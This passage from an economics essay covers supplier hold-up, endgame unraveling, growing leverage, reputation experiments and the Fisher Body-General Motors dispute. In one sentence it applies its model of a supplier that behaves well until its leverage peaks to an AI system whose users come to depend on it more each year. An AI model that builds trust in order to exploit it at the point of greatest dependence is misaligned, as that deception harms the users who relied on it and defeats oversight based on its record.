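But the customer learns nothing from those first eight periods, because both types honor the understanding every time. Its belief is still 1/3 when the ninth begins. A long clean record shows that the supplier hasn't yet had a good enough reason to break the understanding, but it is little evidence of what the supplier will do when it has one.

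The same idea works for Selten's chain. In a version by Kreps and Wilson, which the lecture slides *Chain store paradox* set out, rivals think there is a small chance that the chain prefers a price war. A chain that doesn't prefer one can then gain by acting as if it did. In both cases, the other side must think the player might be the type it is imitating. If a customer is certain that its supplier is an opportunist, the original argument still holds, however long the contract.

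### Does cooperation break down earlier with experience?

In the best-known experiment on endings, *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 first-year economics and business students in Bielefeld play 25 prisoner's dilemma games of ten periods each, and told them they would have a new opponent in each game. Each player earned 60 pfennigs in a period when both cooperated and 10 when both defected. A player who defected on a cooperator earned 145, and the cooperator lost 50.

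The students gradually settled into a pattern: both cooperated for at least four periods, then one or both defected, and neither cooperated again. About 18% of the first five games followed this pattern, compared with 96% of the last five. Players also planned to defect earlier as they gained experience, in period 9.2 on average in the 13th game and 7.4 in the 25th. Some of these figures are estimates, because when an opponent defected first, Selten and Stoecker had to infer the player's intention from written comments and stated expectations. Intended defection moved earlier in all six groups, but at very different speeds. By the last game the group averages ranged from 5.5 to 9.0, and Selten and Stoecker left open whether cooperation would eventually have disappeared.

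They also doubted that Kreps and colleagues had explained such behavior. If players cooperate because each thinks the other might be a committed type, they should cooperate until near the end even in their first game. But the students had to learn to cooperate, and only afterwards discovered the advantage of defecting near the end.

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the explanation by varying how likely players were to meet a cooperative opponent. Each player made 200 choices. One group played 20 ten-round games, keeping the same partner throughout each game. A second group changed partners after every choice, so its members couldn't build a reputation. Players in a third group knew they had a 50% chance of facing a computer that began by cooperating and then copied their previous move. In a fourth group, players knew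 this chance was 0.1%.

Players cooperated most when they had a 50% chance of meeting the computer and least when they changed partners every time, which fits the theory. But even players with no reputation to build kept cooperating some of the time through all 200 choices. Andreoni and Miller concluded that a significant number of people really are altruistic, so it is reasonable for a player to give strangers some benefit of the doubt.

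Their results seemed to contradict the Bielefeld experiment on the effect of experience. Among players who kept the same partner for ten rounds, the first defection came later with practice, on average in round 1.5 of the first game and round 5.5 of the last.

Embrey and colleagues reanalysed the raw data from five experiments with 340 subjects, including Andreoni and Miller's, and then ran a new one. They found that beginners often switch back and forth between cooperation and defection. With practice, most adopt a threshold rule: they cooperate until a certain round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and defect from then on. In Andreoni and Miller's data, the share of play that fits such a rule rose from 29% in the first game to 79% in the last. As the erratic early defections disappear, the average first defection comes later, even if players who already use a threshold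 rule are gradually moving their thresholds earlier.

Both changes appeared in the new experiment, in which New York University students played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds. Each player earned 51 points in a round if both cooperated and 39 if both defected. In an "easy" version, a player who defected on a cooperator earned 63 points and the cooperator earned 22. In a "difficult" version, they earned 87 and 5. In the easy eight-round game, cooperation in the first round rose from 80% in the first 15 games to 88% in the later ones, while cooperation in the last round fell from 9% to 3%. Among pairs that got past the first round, the most common point of breakdown came about one round earlier for every ten games played. So experience makes cooperation break down earlier, but slowly, and only after people have learned to cooperate.

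How much people cooperated at the start depended heavily on what they stood to gain. Take a player in the easy four-round game who thinks that the other will either cooperate until someone defects or defect throughout, and who is choosing between the same two plans. Compared with defection by both sides, cooperation gains 12 points a round, or 48 in all, if the other cooperates, and loses 17 once if the other doesn't. Defecting throughout gains 24 once if the other starts by cooperating. If p is the chance that the other is a cooperator, the two plans are equally good when 48p − 17(1 − p) = 24p, which puts p at 41%. In the other games the figure ranges from 19% to 100%:

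| Game | Chance of a cooperative partner at which cooperating breaks even | Cooperation in round one, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, eight rounds | 19% | 88% |
| Difficult, eight rounds | 41% | 57% |
| Easy, four rounds | 41% | 45% |
| Difficult, four rounds | 100% | 20% |

Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game would have the same break-even chance. If people cooperated more in long games simply because they found it hard to reason back through many rounds, they should have cooperated more in the eight-round game. But first-round cooperation didn't differ significantly between the two. A longer relationship seems to help mainly because it offers more to gain for the same initial risk.

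To test whether cooperation would disappear with enough practice, Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated many more games than anyone could play in an afternoon. In three of the four games, cooperation soon fell below 10%. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation could still be above 80% after a great deal of experience, although it was slowly declining even after 1,000 games. They also describe an experiment by Mao and others in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. Players initially began defecting in earlier rounds, but cooperation had mostly stabilized by the end of the first week. About 40% of the players never defected first, even when this cost them a good deal.

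People who keep cooperating to the end like this aren't the majority everywhere. *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* (Reuben and Suetens, 2011) reports an experiment with 180 subjects in Tilburg. In the main treatment, players chose one action in case the current period was the last and another in case it wasn't. The player who moved second could also make each choice depend on what the first had done. Someone who would return cooperation in an ordinary period but defect on a cooperator in the last one must be cooperating for the sake of future rounds. Most cooperation was of this kind, and individuals tended to keep the same approach from period to period. A customer can therefore reasonably hope, but shouldn't assume, that its supplier is a committed type.

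It is hard to say how far these results apply to suppliers. The sums in the laboratory are small, and both players can defect, while a customer may only be able to stay or leave. Firms also decide in groups. According to the same review, Kagel and McGee found that teams of two defected earlier than individuals and that cooperation between teams unraveled faster. When Hauk and Nagel let players take a safe payoff instead of playing, those who chose to play cooperated much more, but overall cooperation was no higher once the researchers counted those who stayed out. I expect a firm that has seen hundreds of contracts expire to act more like the practiced students than the beginners, but none of these experiments tests that.

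### Getting past the last year

Many contracts end without a hold-up in the final year. Honesty prevents some hold-ups, and the other usual safeguards give the supplier something to lose after its last delivery. The supplier that could take $400,000 in year ten, instead of earning $100,000 by dealing honestly, must have at least $300,000 at stake to be deterred.

One way to arrange this is deferred pay. The customer holds back $300,000 of the price until the contract ends, or the supplier deposits a $300,000 bond with a bank and forfeits the bond if the supplier holds up the customer. This also protects the earlier years. A hold-up in year nine would gain the supplier $300,000 but lose it the next year's $100,000 profit and the $300,000 payment, together worth $360,000 in year nine. The supplier has even more to lose in earlier years, so a single payment at the end can stop the whole relationship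 from unraveling.

But someone has to decide whether the supplier has earned the money. If the customer decides, it can invent a complaint and keep the $300,000, since it has no future business to protect either. An arbitrator would be more neutral, but hold-ups tend to involve matters that outsiders find hard to judge. A supplier with enough leverage can also demand the release of its bond. The bank must therefore be able to refuse payment even when the customer, under pressure, asks it to pay.

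An owner who is about to retire may deal honestly to the end in order to sell the firm's name. Klein and Leffler's shop sign, worthless to an owner who is closing down, may be worth a lot if the firm is sold. If a buyer would pay $350,000 for the firm with a clean name and nothing for it after a hold-up, the owner does better to stay honest. This holds only if the buyer would hear about a hold-up before paying. Otherwise the owner can take the $400,000 from the hold-up and still sell the firm for $350,000.

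The name must also keep attracting customers under its new owner. They have reason to trust it if she hopes to sell it one day too, because she then has the same reason to protect it. This requires each owner to expect that there will be another buyer. If everyone knows that the trade will disappear in 20 years, the last owner will have nobody to sell to and no reason to protect the name. Nobody should then pay the previous owner much for it, which weakens her reason to protect it, and the unraveling continues back from owner to owner, as it did from year to year.

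A supplier with many customers can get similar protection from contracts that end in different years, because one customer's last year is then an ordinary year for the others. Suppose the others bring the supplier $1 million a year in profit with no known end. At a δ of 0.9, losing one-thirtieth of that profit each year from next year onward would cost the supplier $300,000 in present value, enough to deter the final-year hold-up. This works only if the other customers hear of the hold-up, blame the right firm and can leave. If all the contracts expire on the same day, all the customers reach their last year together and the protection disappears.

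An experiment by Kamei and Putterman, which Embrey and colleagues also describe, comes closest to testing this. Players could choose their partners for a series of games with known ends. Cooperation collapsed at the end of one game after another, but when players could learn enough about each other's past conduct, they worked harder to build good reputations and cooperated more as they gained experience.

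These calculations assume that a hold-up would bring in $400,000 whichever year it happened. If the customer's dependence grows until a hold-up in year ten would bring in $800,000, a bond of $300,000 is no longer enough.

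## What changes when the supplier's leverage is still growing?

A supplier whose leverage is growing has an extra reason to behave well for now, because a hold-up will bring in more later. This reason disappears when the leverage stops growing, which is also when a hold-up would do the customer the most harm.

### The decisive demand

So far, the supplier has had to weigh what it gains from a hold-up against the business it loses afterwards. This no longer restrains a supplier that can make a decisive demand, which is one so large that, once the customer has met it, the supplier neither needs the customer's future business nor fears its retaliation. For example, the owner of a parts maker might demand enough money to retire on, or ownership of the only other factory that can make the part.

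A supplier that earns $10,000 a year from honest dealing and has a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 values dealing honestly forever at $100,000. If the customer comes to depend on it so heavily that a hold-up would bring in $500,000, the business it would lose is worth only a fifth of the gain. The customer would have to raise the supplier's profit to $50,000 a year to make honest dealing worth as much as the hold-up. Threatening harsher retaliation doesn't help if meeting the supplier's demand would leave the customer unable to retaliate.

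Size alone doesn't make a demand decisive. A supplier that takes $500,000 still has something to fear if a court can make it repay the money, or if other customers worth more than that will leave when they hear about it. Once a demand is decisive, the customer has to rely on protections that work before it pays, such as another source of supply, or on the supplier being a committed type that wouldn't make the demand at all.

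### When it pays to wait

Suppose that a hold-up would bring in G(now) this year and G(next) next year, and that there is a chance h that the customer replaces the supplier in between. A supplier that intends to hold the customer up sooner or later should wait at least one more year if

π + δ(1 − h)G(next) > G(now).

A supplier that waits earns another year's honest profit, π, and keeps the chance of a later hold-up. It should discount the gain from that hold-up for the delay and for the risk that it won't be there to carry out the hold-up.

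The rule covers only one year ahead, so it can miss a large jump in the supplier's leverage further off. Suppose the supplier above could take $60,000 by holding up the customer this year (year zero) or in any of the next nine years, but $500,000 in year ten, when the customer opens a plant designed around the supplier's part. If it waited until year ten, it would first earn ten years of honest profit, worth about $65,000 today. The hold-up would be worth about $174,000 today.

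| The supplier's plan | Value today if the customer never replaces it | Value today with a 20% chance of replacement each year |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the customer up now | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Deal honestly for as long as it can | $100,000 | about $36,000 |
| Deal honestly for ten years, then demand $500,000 | about $239,000 | about $53,000 |

A supplier whose leverage is still growing waits if it is safe from replacement. It would turn down any hold-up worth less than $239,000 today, while a supplier whose leverage had stopped growing would take anything above $100,000. If the first supplier faces a 20% chance of replacement each year, it does best to hold up the buyer now, since the break-even chance is about 18%.

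These results depend on how the leverage grows. If the possible gain rose steadily by about 24% a year, from $60,000 to $500,000, a supplier facing a 20% chance of replacement would wait two years and then take about $92,000. If the jump to $500,000 were instead only eight years away, the same supplier would wait for it, because waiting would be worth about $69,000.

### What a clean record shows

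Suppose a customer sees its supplier pass up a hold-up worth $150,000. An ordinary opportunist would have taken the money, but a committed supplier and one waiting for the $500,000 hold-up would both have passed it up.

Suppose the customer initially saw a 50% chance that the supplier was an ordinary opportunist, a 25% chance that it was committed to dealing honestly, and a 25% chance that it was waiting to make a decisive demand. The customer can now rule out the ordinary opportunist, so the other two chances rise to 50% each. It now has reason to think both an honest supplier and a decisive demand are twice as likely as before.

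More years of good conduct won't distinguish an honest supplier from one waiting for its leverage to peak, unless the supplier passes up a gain worth more than waiting. The value of waiting rises as the peak approaches. In the example, it is $239,000 ten years before the peak and $460,000 one year before. The same would be true of an AI system whose users depended on it more each year.

### Temptation in a boom

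Economists first studied this kind of changing temptation among firms that collude to keep prices high. In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984; published 1986), each firm learns how strong demand is before it sets its price. A firm that slightly undercuts the others captures the whole market, and the others then compete so hard that nobody makes a profit again. The gain from cheating rises with this year's demand, but the punishment stays the same because it consists of lost future profits, and next year's demand doesn't depend on this year's.

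Suppose two firms can each make $10,000 in an ordinary year and $40,000 in a boom, which comes one year in ten. A firm that cheats doubles its profit for one year, so it gains $10,000 in an ordinary year and $40,000 in a boom. At a δ of 0.7, the future profits it would lose are worth about $27,000. The firms can charge the full monopoly price in ordinary years, but in a boom they have to lower it until each makes about $27,000, so that the gain from cheating doesn't exceed the lost future profits.

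No firm in this model cheats, because they all reduce the gain from cheating before it becomes too tempting. A customer could do something similar by relying less on its supplier when a hold-up would be most profitable. But it can only do this if it can predict those times and do without some of the supply, and in a boom it usually needs all the parts it can get.

Rotemberg and Saloner point to price wars among American railroads in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s, which broke out when demand was high. They also found that cement prices tended to fall in good times, contrary to the common belief that price wars come with recessions. This evidence concerns sellers cheating each other, so it bears only indirectly on hold-up. In a model of banks that sell the loans they make, Winton and Yerramilli find that a bank's reputation is less likely to keep it monitoring its borrowers during rare,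 large lending booms, especially if that reputation was already weak.

In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, booms are temporary, so a firm that doesn't cheat during one can't expect a better chance the next year. If the firms expected an even bigger boom to follow, each would have more to lose by cheating now. Similarly, a supplier whose leverage is growing has more to lose by exploiting its customer now. The risk of hold-up is greatest once the supplier thinks its leverage has peaked, which may be earlier or later than the customer thinks.

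### Building trust in order to betray it

The supplier may not know when the peak will come either. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The other becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate information or useful service, and Sobel works out when exploiting that credibility is worthwhile. In one version, the importance of each decision varies at random. In another, described in *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022), a lender decides how much to lend to a borrower who could be a friend or an enemy, and the loans grow gradually as long as the borrower doesn't default.

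A supplier that is waiting for a large hold-up is especially hard to detect when the stakes vary at random. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that a hold-up is worth $500,000, perhaps because the customer has an urgent order, and that otherwise it is worth $60,000. A supplier that earns $10,000 a year and faces no risk of replacement would turn down any hold-up worth less than about $289,000, so it passes up every $60,000 opportunity and takes the first $500,000 one. There is a 35% chance that no $500,000 opportunity comes up in the first ten years, in which case the supplier will have a perfect record.

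Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how spies should exploit a secret source of intelligence, observe that in models of this kind trust-building typically comes before exploitation. This doesn't mean that most trust-building ends in exploitation, because the models include people who would betray someone for a large enough gain, and how common such people are is a separate question.

A supplier's temptation can also grow for reasons unrelated to the customer. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (Halac, 2012) models an employer that promises bonuses no court will enforce. Only the employer knows how well it would do if the relationship ended. It might, for example, be planning to close the factory and start again somewhere else. An employer with a good alternative loses little by breaking its promises, so it wants to look like one that needs its workers. If it succeeds,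 it can promise large bonuses, get hard work in return and then refuse to pay.

An employer that needs its workers can't prove it through the contract it offers. Any contract meant to show commitment would appeal even more to an employer with a good alternative, which would collect the same effort and then not pay for it. Halac shows that workers can learn for certain which kind of employer they have only when it breaks a promise or turns down an offer. Until then, they may work harder over time as they become more convinced that the employer needs them, even though a default is also becoming more likely.

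Suppose a supplier could take $60,000 in a hold-up but would lose the customer by doing so. If it has no other use for its capacity, future business deters any hold-up worth up to $100,000, so it doesn't hold the customer up. If it has secretly found another buyer who would bring in $8,000 a year, losing this customer would reduce its income by only $2,000 a year. The limit falls to $28,000, and it holds the customer up. The customer's own dependence hasn't changed, so nothing on the customer's side would have warned it.

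Both of Halac's employers would keep some kind of agreement if the workers knew the facts, unlike Sobel's enemy, who is bad by nature. Halac argues that this assumption suits situations where people don't differ much, which probably describes most suppliers better than a division into friends and enemies. The incentive to bluff also depends on who sets the terms. When the workers make the offers, an employer that needs them has a reason to exaggerate its alternatives, so that they will ask for less.

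### When the weakening side moves first

Political scientists have studied the same problem between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argued that a rising state can't credibly promise not to use its strength later, so a declining state may attack while it still has a chance, even though a peaceful bargain would leave both better off. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell traced several apparently different causes of war to large, rapid shifts in power.

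A declining state will fight if its power is about to fall too fast for the rising state to compensate it. Suppose that two states dispute a territory worth 100, which yields 10 a year, and that a war would cost each of them 10. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning this year, so fighting is worth 60 to it. Next year its chance will be 30%, so fighting will be worth 20, and it expects the rising state to leave it no more than that. The most the rising state can offer now is all of this year's income. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, accepting that offer would be worth 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28, so the declining state fights. If its chance were to fall only to 66%, accepting would be worth just over 60, and it would keep the peace.

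A customer whose dependence is about to jump is like the declining state. Suppose the customer gains $20,000 a year from the relationship, and leaving would cost it $60,000 today but $500,000 next year. If it expects the supplier to demand the full $500,000 next year, staying costs it $430,000 on balance, so it leaves now. Dealing honestly forever would have been worth $200,000 to the customer and $100,000 to the supplier. The supplier can't bind itself not to make the demand, even though both would gain if it could.

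If the supplier notices the customer preparing to leave, it has a strong reason to take the $60,000 before its leverage collapses.

### Finding another supplier early

A customer with more warning can stay and bring in a second supplier before the first supplier's leverage peaks, without ending its dependence completely. In the ten-year example, if the second supplier cuts the largest possible hold-up from $500,000 to $100,000, the prospect of future business is again enough to deter the first supplier. Since a loss of $500,000 in year ten is equivalent to one of $174,000 today, the second supplier would be worth up to about $27,000 a year to the customer over the ten years.

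Diversifying can provoke the hold-up it is meant to prevent. If a visible search for a replacement raises the supplier's chance of being replaced from zero to 20% a year, the supplier will hold the customer up immediately. The customer may still prefer that, because it loses $60,000 now instead of suffering a later loss worth $174,000 in today's money. It would do better still to build up the second source quietly, or while the first supplier can take very little.

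Many customers won't look for a second source while the first is doing well. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) cites a survey by Egan and Mody of American firms buying from poorer countries. Buyers preferred suppliers they knew, and commonly took on new ones only when they expected to outgrow their current suppliers' capacity or when those suppliers couldn't meet changing quality or price requirements. This makes sense in Rauch and Watson's own model, because the customer already knows its present supplier is good and would have to spend time and money to find out whether another one is.

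The survey concerns ordinary buying decisions, not hold-up, but it suggests a problem for customers who hope to diversify in time. A supplier that is waiting for its leverage to peak provides excellent service, which gives the customer little reason to look elsewhere. Waiting can therefore add to the supplier's leverage, as well as allow time for it to grow for other reasons.

### Starting small

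Another precaution is to begin with small orders and increase them only if all goes well. The buyers in Rauch and Watson's paper do this to find out whether a new supplier can deliver on time and to the right standard. A small order works well for exposing a supplier that can't make the part, but a capable, dishonest supplier can fill it properly and wait for a bigger order before cheating.

Hua and Watson study how fast a relationship should grow when one party may be dishonest. In each period of their model, a principal decides how much to trust an agent, who then cooperates or betrays. The benefit of cooperation, the agent's gain from betrayal and the principal's loss from it all grow in proportion to the amount of trust. Some agents would cooperate forever at a steady level of trust. Others gain so much from betrayal that they will eventually betray. The principal wants them to do so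 while little is at stake, but if trust grows too quickly, they wait until more is at stake.

The waiting rule limits how quickly trust can grow. Suppose that an agent earns 1 from a period of cooperation and 15 from a betrayal, and that δ is 0.9. If trust grows by a fraction g each period, waiting one period to betray is worth 1 + 0.9 × 15 × (1 + g). This is less than the 15 from betraying now only if g is below about 3.7%. At that rate, trust takes more than 60 periods to grow from a tenth of its full level to the full level. If a betrayal is worth 50 times the profit from cooperating, trust can grow by almost 9% a period, and the same increase takes about 27 periods. The most tempted agents are therefore the easiest to expose, and exposing those who are only somewhat too tempted to be safe takes the longest.

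Hua and Watson show that a relationship that starts small and grows gradually can lead to lasting cooperation whatever the initial mix of agents. Watson had already shown in *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) that when two partners have doubts about each other, good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are at first.

Laboratory evidence supports this. Hua and Watson describe an experiment by Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson in which players chose the stakes of a two-round prisoner's dilemma and kept them low at first to establish cooperation. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan likewise found that players who seriously doubted each other could build trust when they were able to start small and raise the stakes gradually.

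But starting small works only if the customer controls how fast the stakes grow. It can choose the size of its next order but may have much less control over its dependence, which also grows as its staff forget how to do without the supplier or other suppliers go out of business. In the ten-year example, the possible hold-up jumps from $60,000 to $500,000 in one year. The $60,000 is also too small to tempt a supplier that earns $10,000 a year, because future business alone is enough to deter a hold-up of that size, so the customer would learn nothing from nine years of good conduct at that level.

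### Giving the supplier a growing share

The customer can make honesty more profitable as the supplier's leverage grows, instead of limiting that leverage. Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, studies agreements in which one party can break its word during a period while the other must keep its word for that period. He proves that, if the temptation to break it is strong enough to matter, every efficient agreement eventually reaches the best terms for the party that can break its word.

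One of Ray's examples is a lender and a borrower. The borrower can keep everything it produces with a loan and never repay, but then it gets no more loans from that lender. In the early years of an efficient agreement, the loans grow and the borrower hands over almost everything it produces. Later the lender recovers only its money and the interest it could have earned elsewhere, and the borrower keeps the rest. Larger loans let the borrower take more by defaulting, but it also expects to keep more from future loans if it repays. Ray notes that Thomas and Worrall found a similar pattern in 1994 for foreign investment, where terms move over time in favor of a host country that could seize the investor's property.

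A growing share is a form of deferred pay. In the ten-year example, the customer could promise the supplier a profit of $50,000 a year from year ten onward. That promise would be worth $500,000 in year ten, just enough to match the hold-up. It is worth $174,000 today, so it also deters the $60,000 hold-up even if the supplier only breaks even for the first ten years.

The customer gains little from this, since the $50,000 a year is worth exactly as much as the $500,000 hold-up. In effect, the customer has agreed to pay for the hold-up in instalments, though it keeps its supplier and recovers some of the cost by paying less in the early years. If the relationship produces only $30,000 a year for the two firms combined, even giving all of it to the supplier can deter a hold-up of at most $300,000, so the promise fails.

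A growing share is also less effective with an impatient supplier. Thomas and Worrall (2010), in *Dynamic Relational Contracts with Credit Constraints*, note that the case for delaying rewards is weaker if the party that might break its word is less patient than the other. A supplier with a δ of 0.7 would value $50,000 a year at only about $167,000, so the customer would have to pay it $150,000 a year to deter a $500,000 hold-up.

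The customer has to keep its promises too. Thomas and Worrall study a model where both parties invest and either can break the agreement, and find that an efficient agreement delays the rewards of at most one party. The agreement eventually settles into a steady pattern, and if full efficiency is unattainable, each party then gains barely enough from the agreement to keep it. Such an agreement might not survive an unforeseen rise in the supplier's leverage.

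### Why pay a demand that the supplier can repeat?

If the customer pays $500,000 and still depends on the supplier, nothing stops the supplier from demanding another $500,000 next year. Someone who pays a blackmailer has the same problem if the blackmailer keeps a copy of the photographs. A customer that expects a second demand won't pay $500,000 for one more year of supply.

Suppose replacing the supplier would cost the customer $500,000, whether this year or next. At a δ of 0.9, waiting a year saves the customer $50,000 in present value, so that is the most it will pay above the ordinary price to keep the supplier for another year. If the supplier demands that much every year, it collects $500,000 in present value. It therefore still has reason to wait until its leverage peaks, but it can no longer secure the whole sum with a single demand. It needs the customer to keep paying, and the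 customer can use the time to look for a way out.

To get the whole sum at once, the supplier has to offer something it can't take back. It could hand over the designs for the part, or enough stock to last until a replacement is ready. Doing so gives up its leverage, so it must be sure that the customer can't then recover the money or otherwise punish it.

A customer will also agree to a large demand if the supplier's leverage is temporary. A ship's owner can pay for a tow in a storm without worrying that the tug's captain will demand more next week. A manufacturer with one urgent order is in a similar position if it expects to be able to replace the supplier afterwards. Because the leverage won't last, the supplier will find it hard to repeat the demand and has a strong reason to make it now.

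The worst case for the customer is a demand that increases the supplier's leverage, such as ownership of the only other factory. Fearon described a similar problem with strategic territory. A state may refuse to give up land that is worth little in itself because whoever holds it will be better placed to demand more. The customer should likewise count everything the supplier could take later as part of what it gives up by agreeing. It may do better to refuse while it still can, even if refusing does it great harm. It will give in only if it underestimates the later demands, hopes that the supplier will stop at one, or can't survive the interruption that refusing would bring.

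## What have real suppliers done when breaking the understanding paid?

Suppliers do sometimes break an understanding when events make that profitable, but even the best-known case of hold-up, Fisher Body's dealings with General Motors (GM) in the 1920s, is disputed. Studies of rose and coffee exporters give firmer numbers, though mostly about broken promises rather than hold-up. In the largest recent cases, Russia and China restricted supplies that their customers could not quickly replace.

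### General Motors and Fisher Body

Six brothers ran Fisher Body, the largest maker of car bodies in the United States. In 1919 GM agreed to buy nearly all its bodies from the firm for ten years. GM also paid $27.6 million for 60% of the shares, but for the first five years a voting trust held those shares and could not act without the eldest brother's consent.

GM's promise to buy only from Fisher Body protected Fisher Body's new plants, because GM could no longer demand a lower price by threatening to leave. GM then needed protection from Fisher Body, so the contract set the price at Fisher Body's variable cost (such as wages and materials) plus 17.6%. Klein (2000), in *Fisher—General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, interprets the 17.6% as covering factories and overheads.

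This formula overpaid Fisher Body if its sales grew much faster than its factories. Suppose the firm spent $10 million a year on wages and materials and $1.76 million on factories and overheads, so that the price just covered both. If wages and materials tripled while factory and overhead costs only doubled, the allowance would bring in $5.28 million to cover costs of $3.52 million. Fisher Body also received about $1.18 for every extra dollar it spent on labor, but nothing directly for a new factory.

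Demand for closed car bodies, which have a fixed roof, jumped between 1924 and 1926. GM's production rose from about 590,000 vehicles to 1.23 million, and closed cars went from 43% to 72% of the industry's sales. Klein estimates that Fisher Body's sales of closed bodies to GM roughly tripled.

In 1925 GM wanted a large body plant next to its Buick factory in Flint, Michigan. Fisher Body preferred to keep making Buick bodies in Detroit, 57 miles away, where it also supplied Chrysler. GM had to pay for the freight and extra handling, plus 17.6%, and the contract tied it to Fisher Body until 1929. On Klein's account, the surge in demand had pushed the relationship outside its self-enforcing range, and Fisher Body was using the contract's wording to press for a large payment before it would adjust. GM bought the other 40% of the firm in 1926, opened a body plant in Flint that November and closed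 the Detroit plant the next year.

GM's president, Alfred Sloan, later testified that buying the 40% had been "a must". He said this in an antitrust case in the early 1950s, more than 25 years after the purchase.

### Was it a hold-up?

Klein, Crawford and Alchian first told the story in 1978 with a different complaint, that Fisher Body had refused to put its plants next to GM's. Klein later added that Fisher Body had used too much labor because the formula rewarded it for doing so. Ronald Coase, whose 1937 essay began the economic theory of the firm, examined both claims in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000). He found that Fisher Body had built its new body plants of 1922–25 beside GM's factories, and he found no evidence that it had used too much labor. According to Brooks, who helped Coase with the research, Klein now accepts that Fisher Body put none of its plants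 in the wrong place.

Coase also doubted that the brothers had a motive. By 1924 three of them sat on GM's board and its executive committee, and in 1925 one became head of Cadillac. Wasteful methods would also have reduced Fisher Body's profits on its sales to other carmakers. He thought concern for future business and their reputation would have restrained the brothers anyway. Klein replies that the brothers owned about 20% of Fisher Body and less than 2% of GM. Moving $1 million from GM to Fisher Body would therefore have gained them about $200,000 and cost them less than $20,000.

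Others explain the merger differently. Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, attributes it mainly to GM's fear that the Fisher brothers would leave and to the difficulty of financing new plants. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, argue that the two firms trusted each other before the merger, contrary to Klein's account of opportunism. They think GM wanted to coordinate production and inventories better, according to the summary in *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006). Coase eventually called the Flint argument "a normal business dispute". He dismissed the wider story as "a product of the imagination", a phrase Klein quotes in *Ben Klein's Reply to Coase* (2007).

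Klein then moved the hold-up to an earlier date. In *The Economic Lessons of Fisher Body-General Motors*, Klein (2007) argues that Fisher Body got GM to pay for half of the investment in new body plants, contrary to the firms' original agreement. The price formula still included an allowance for factories, so GM was paying for some of them twice. In *Asset specificity and holdups*, Klein dates this to 1922, when GM first asked for smaller plants beside its own.

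Brooks objects that the contract didn't specify who should pay for such plants. If Fisher Body had turned down GM's orders, GM could have bought bodies elsewhere or made its own. Fisher Body also had an honest reason to ask for money, because spreading its production over GM's sites would weaken its position with other carmakers. Minutes of a July 1922 meeting show that the eldest brother, Fred Fisher, suggested building the plants on GM's land and leasing them. His proposal could have been a hold-up, or a way for the two firms to share a cost that neither had foreseen.

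The new version is also harder to test. Klein expects two well-informed firms to settle quickly, so a successful hold-up needn't cause badly placed plants or lost output. The only result would then be a new division of the costs, which an ordinary negotiation also produces. Klein's accounts differ on who came out ahead. In 2000 he described GM's purchase of the last 40% as the payment Fisher Body had been holding out for, but in the later article he writes that the terms gave Fisher Body no continuing return from its hold-up.

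Victor Goldberg argued in 2008 that no court would have enforced the contract. Klein (2008), in *GM-Fisher*, answers that both firms believed it was binding and acted accordingly.

The part of the story that still stands after the dispute is a good example of an endgame problem. A plant finished in 1926 would have had only about three years of guaranteed business, after which GM could have held up Fisher Body. Sloan wrote in February 1926 that GM's position was getting stronger as time passed. In May, Fisher Body's directors told their shareholders that the contract had been very profitable and would soon run out. So Fisher Body's leverage was probably falling by the time it sold, and nothing here suggests that it had waited years for the best moment to use it.

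The clearest hold-up came after the merger. In 1933–34 the brothers, by then GM employees, threatened to leave together unless GM gave them options on 200,000 of its shares. GM gave them half that number, worth about $1.1 million by Klein's estimate. Freeland concludes that owning Fisher Body had made GM easier to hold up, since it could buy the factories but not what the brothers knew. Klein accepts that this may have been a hold-up, but thinks the word fits 1925–26 better. The 1933–34 demand fits the definition used so far more easily, because the brothers asked for better terms and threatened to withdraw if they didn't get them, though employees who ask for a raise often do the same.

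### What a rose exporter could gain by breaking its word

Macchiavello and Morjaria (2023), in *Relational Contracts*, review attempts to measure how strongly future business usually restrains suppliers, which one disputed case can't show. These include their own 2015 study of Kenyan exporters who sell roses directly to foreign buyers. Roses spoil quickly, and a court couldn't easily establish their condition on arrival, so each side has to trust the other. Exporters can also sell through the Dutch flower auction, whose prices show what they would gain by breaking a promise.

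Suppose an exporter has promised a buyer roses for $10,000 that would fetch $14,000 at auction. The exporter could gain $4,000 by selling them there, and the buyer could gain $10,000 by taking them and refusing to pay. These gains add up to $14,000, the auction value of the roses, so by Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's condition the relationship has to be worth at least that much to both sides together.

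The temptation is usually greatest in the week of Valentine's Day, when auction prices are about 40% above those of an average week and exporters ship more. If the two sides already trade as much as their trust allows, a 10% rise in that week's auction price should reduce shipments by about 10%, keeping the amount at stake the same. Macchiavello and Morjaria couldn't reject this pattern in the export records, so they used the Valentine's shipments to estimate what each relationship was worth. The average was 384% of a week's turnover.

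That is just under four weeks' trade. Macchiavello and Morjaria consider it large compared with estimates of what it costs a firm to start exporting. They add that such a large value doesn't mean the market works well, because it suggests that many less valuable relationships never start. Failing to reject a pattern is weaker evidence than confirming it. If the two sides could safely have traded more, the relationships were worth more than the estimate. Still, the loss of four weeks' trade would do little to deter a supplier whose customer needed a year to replace it.

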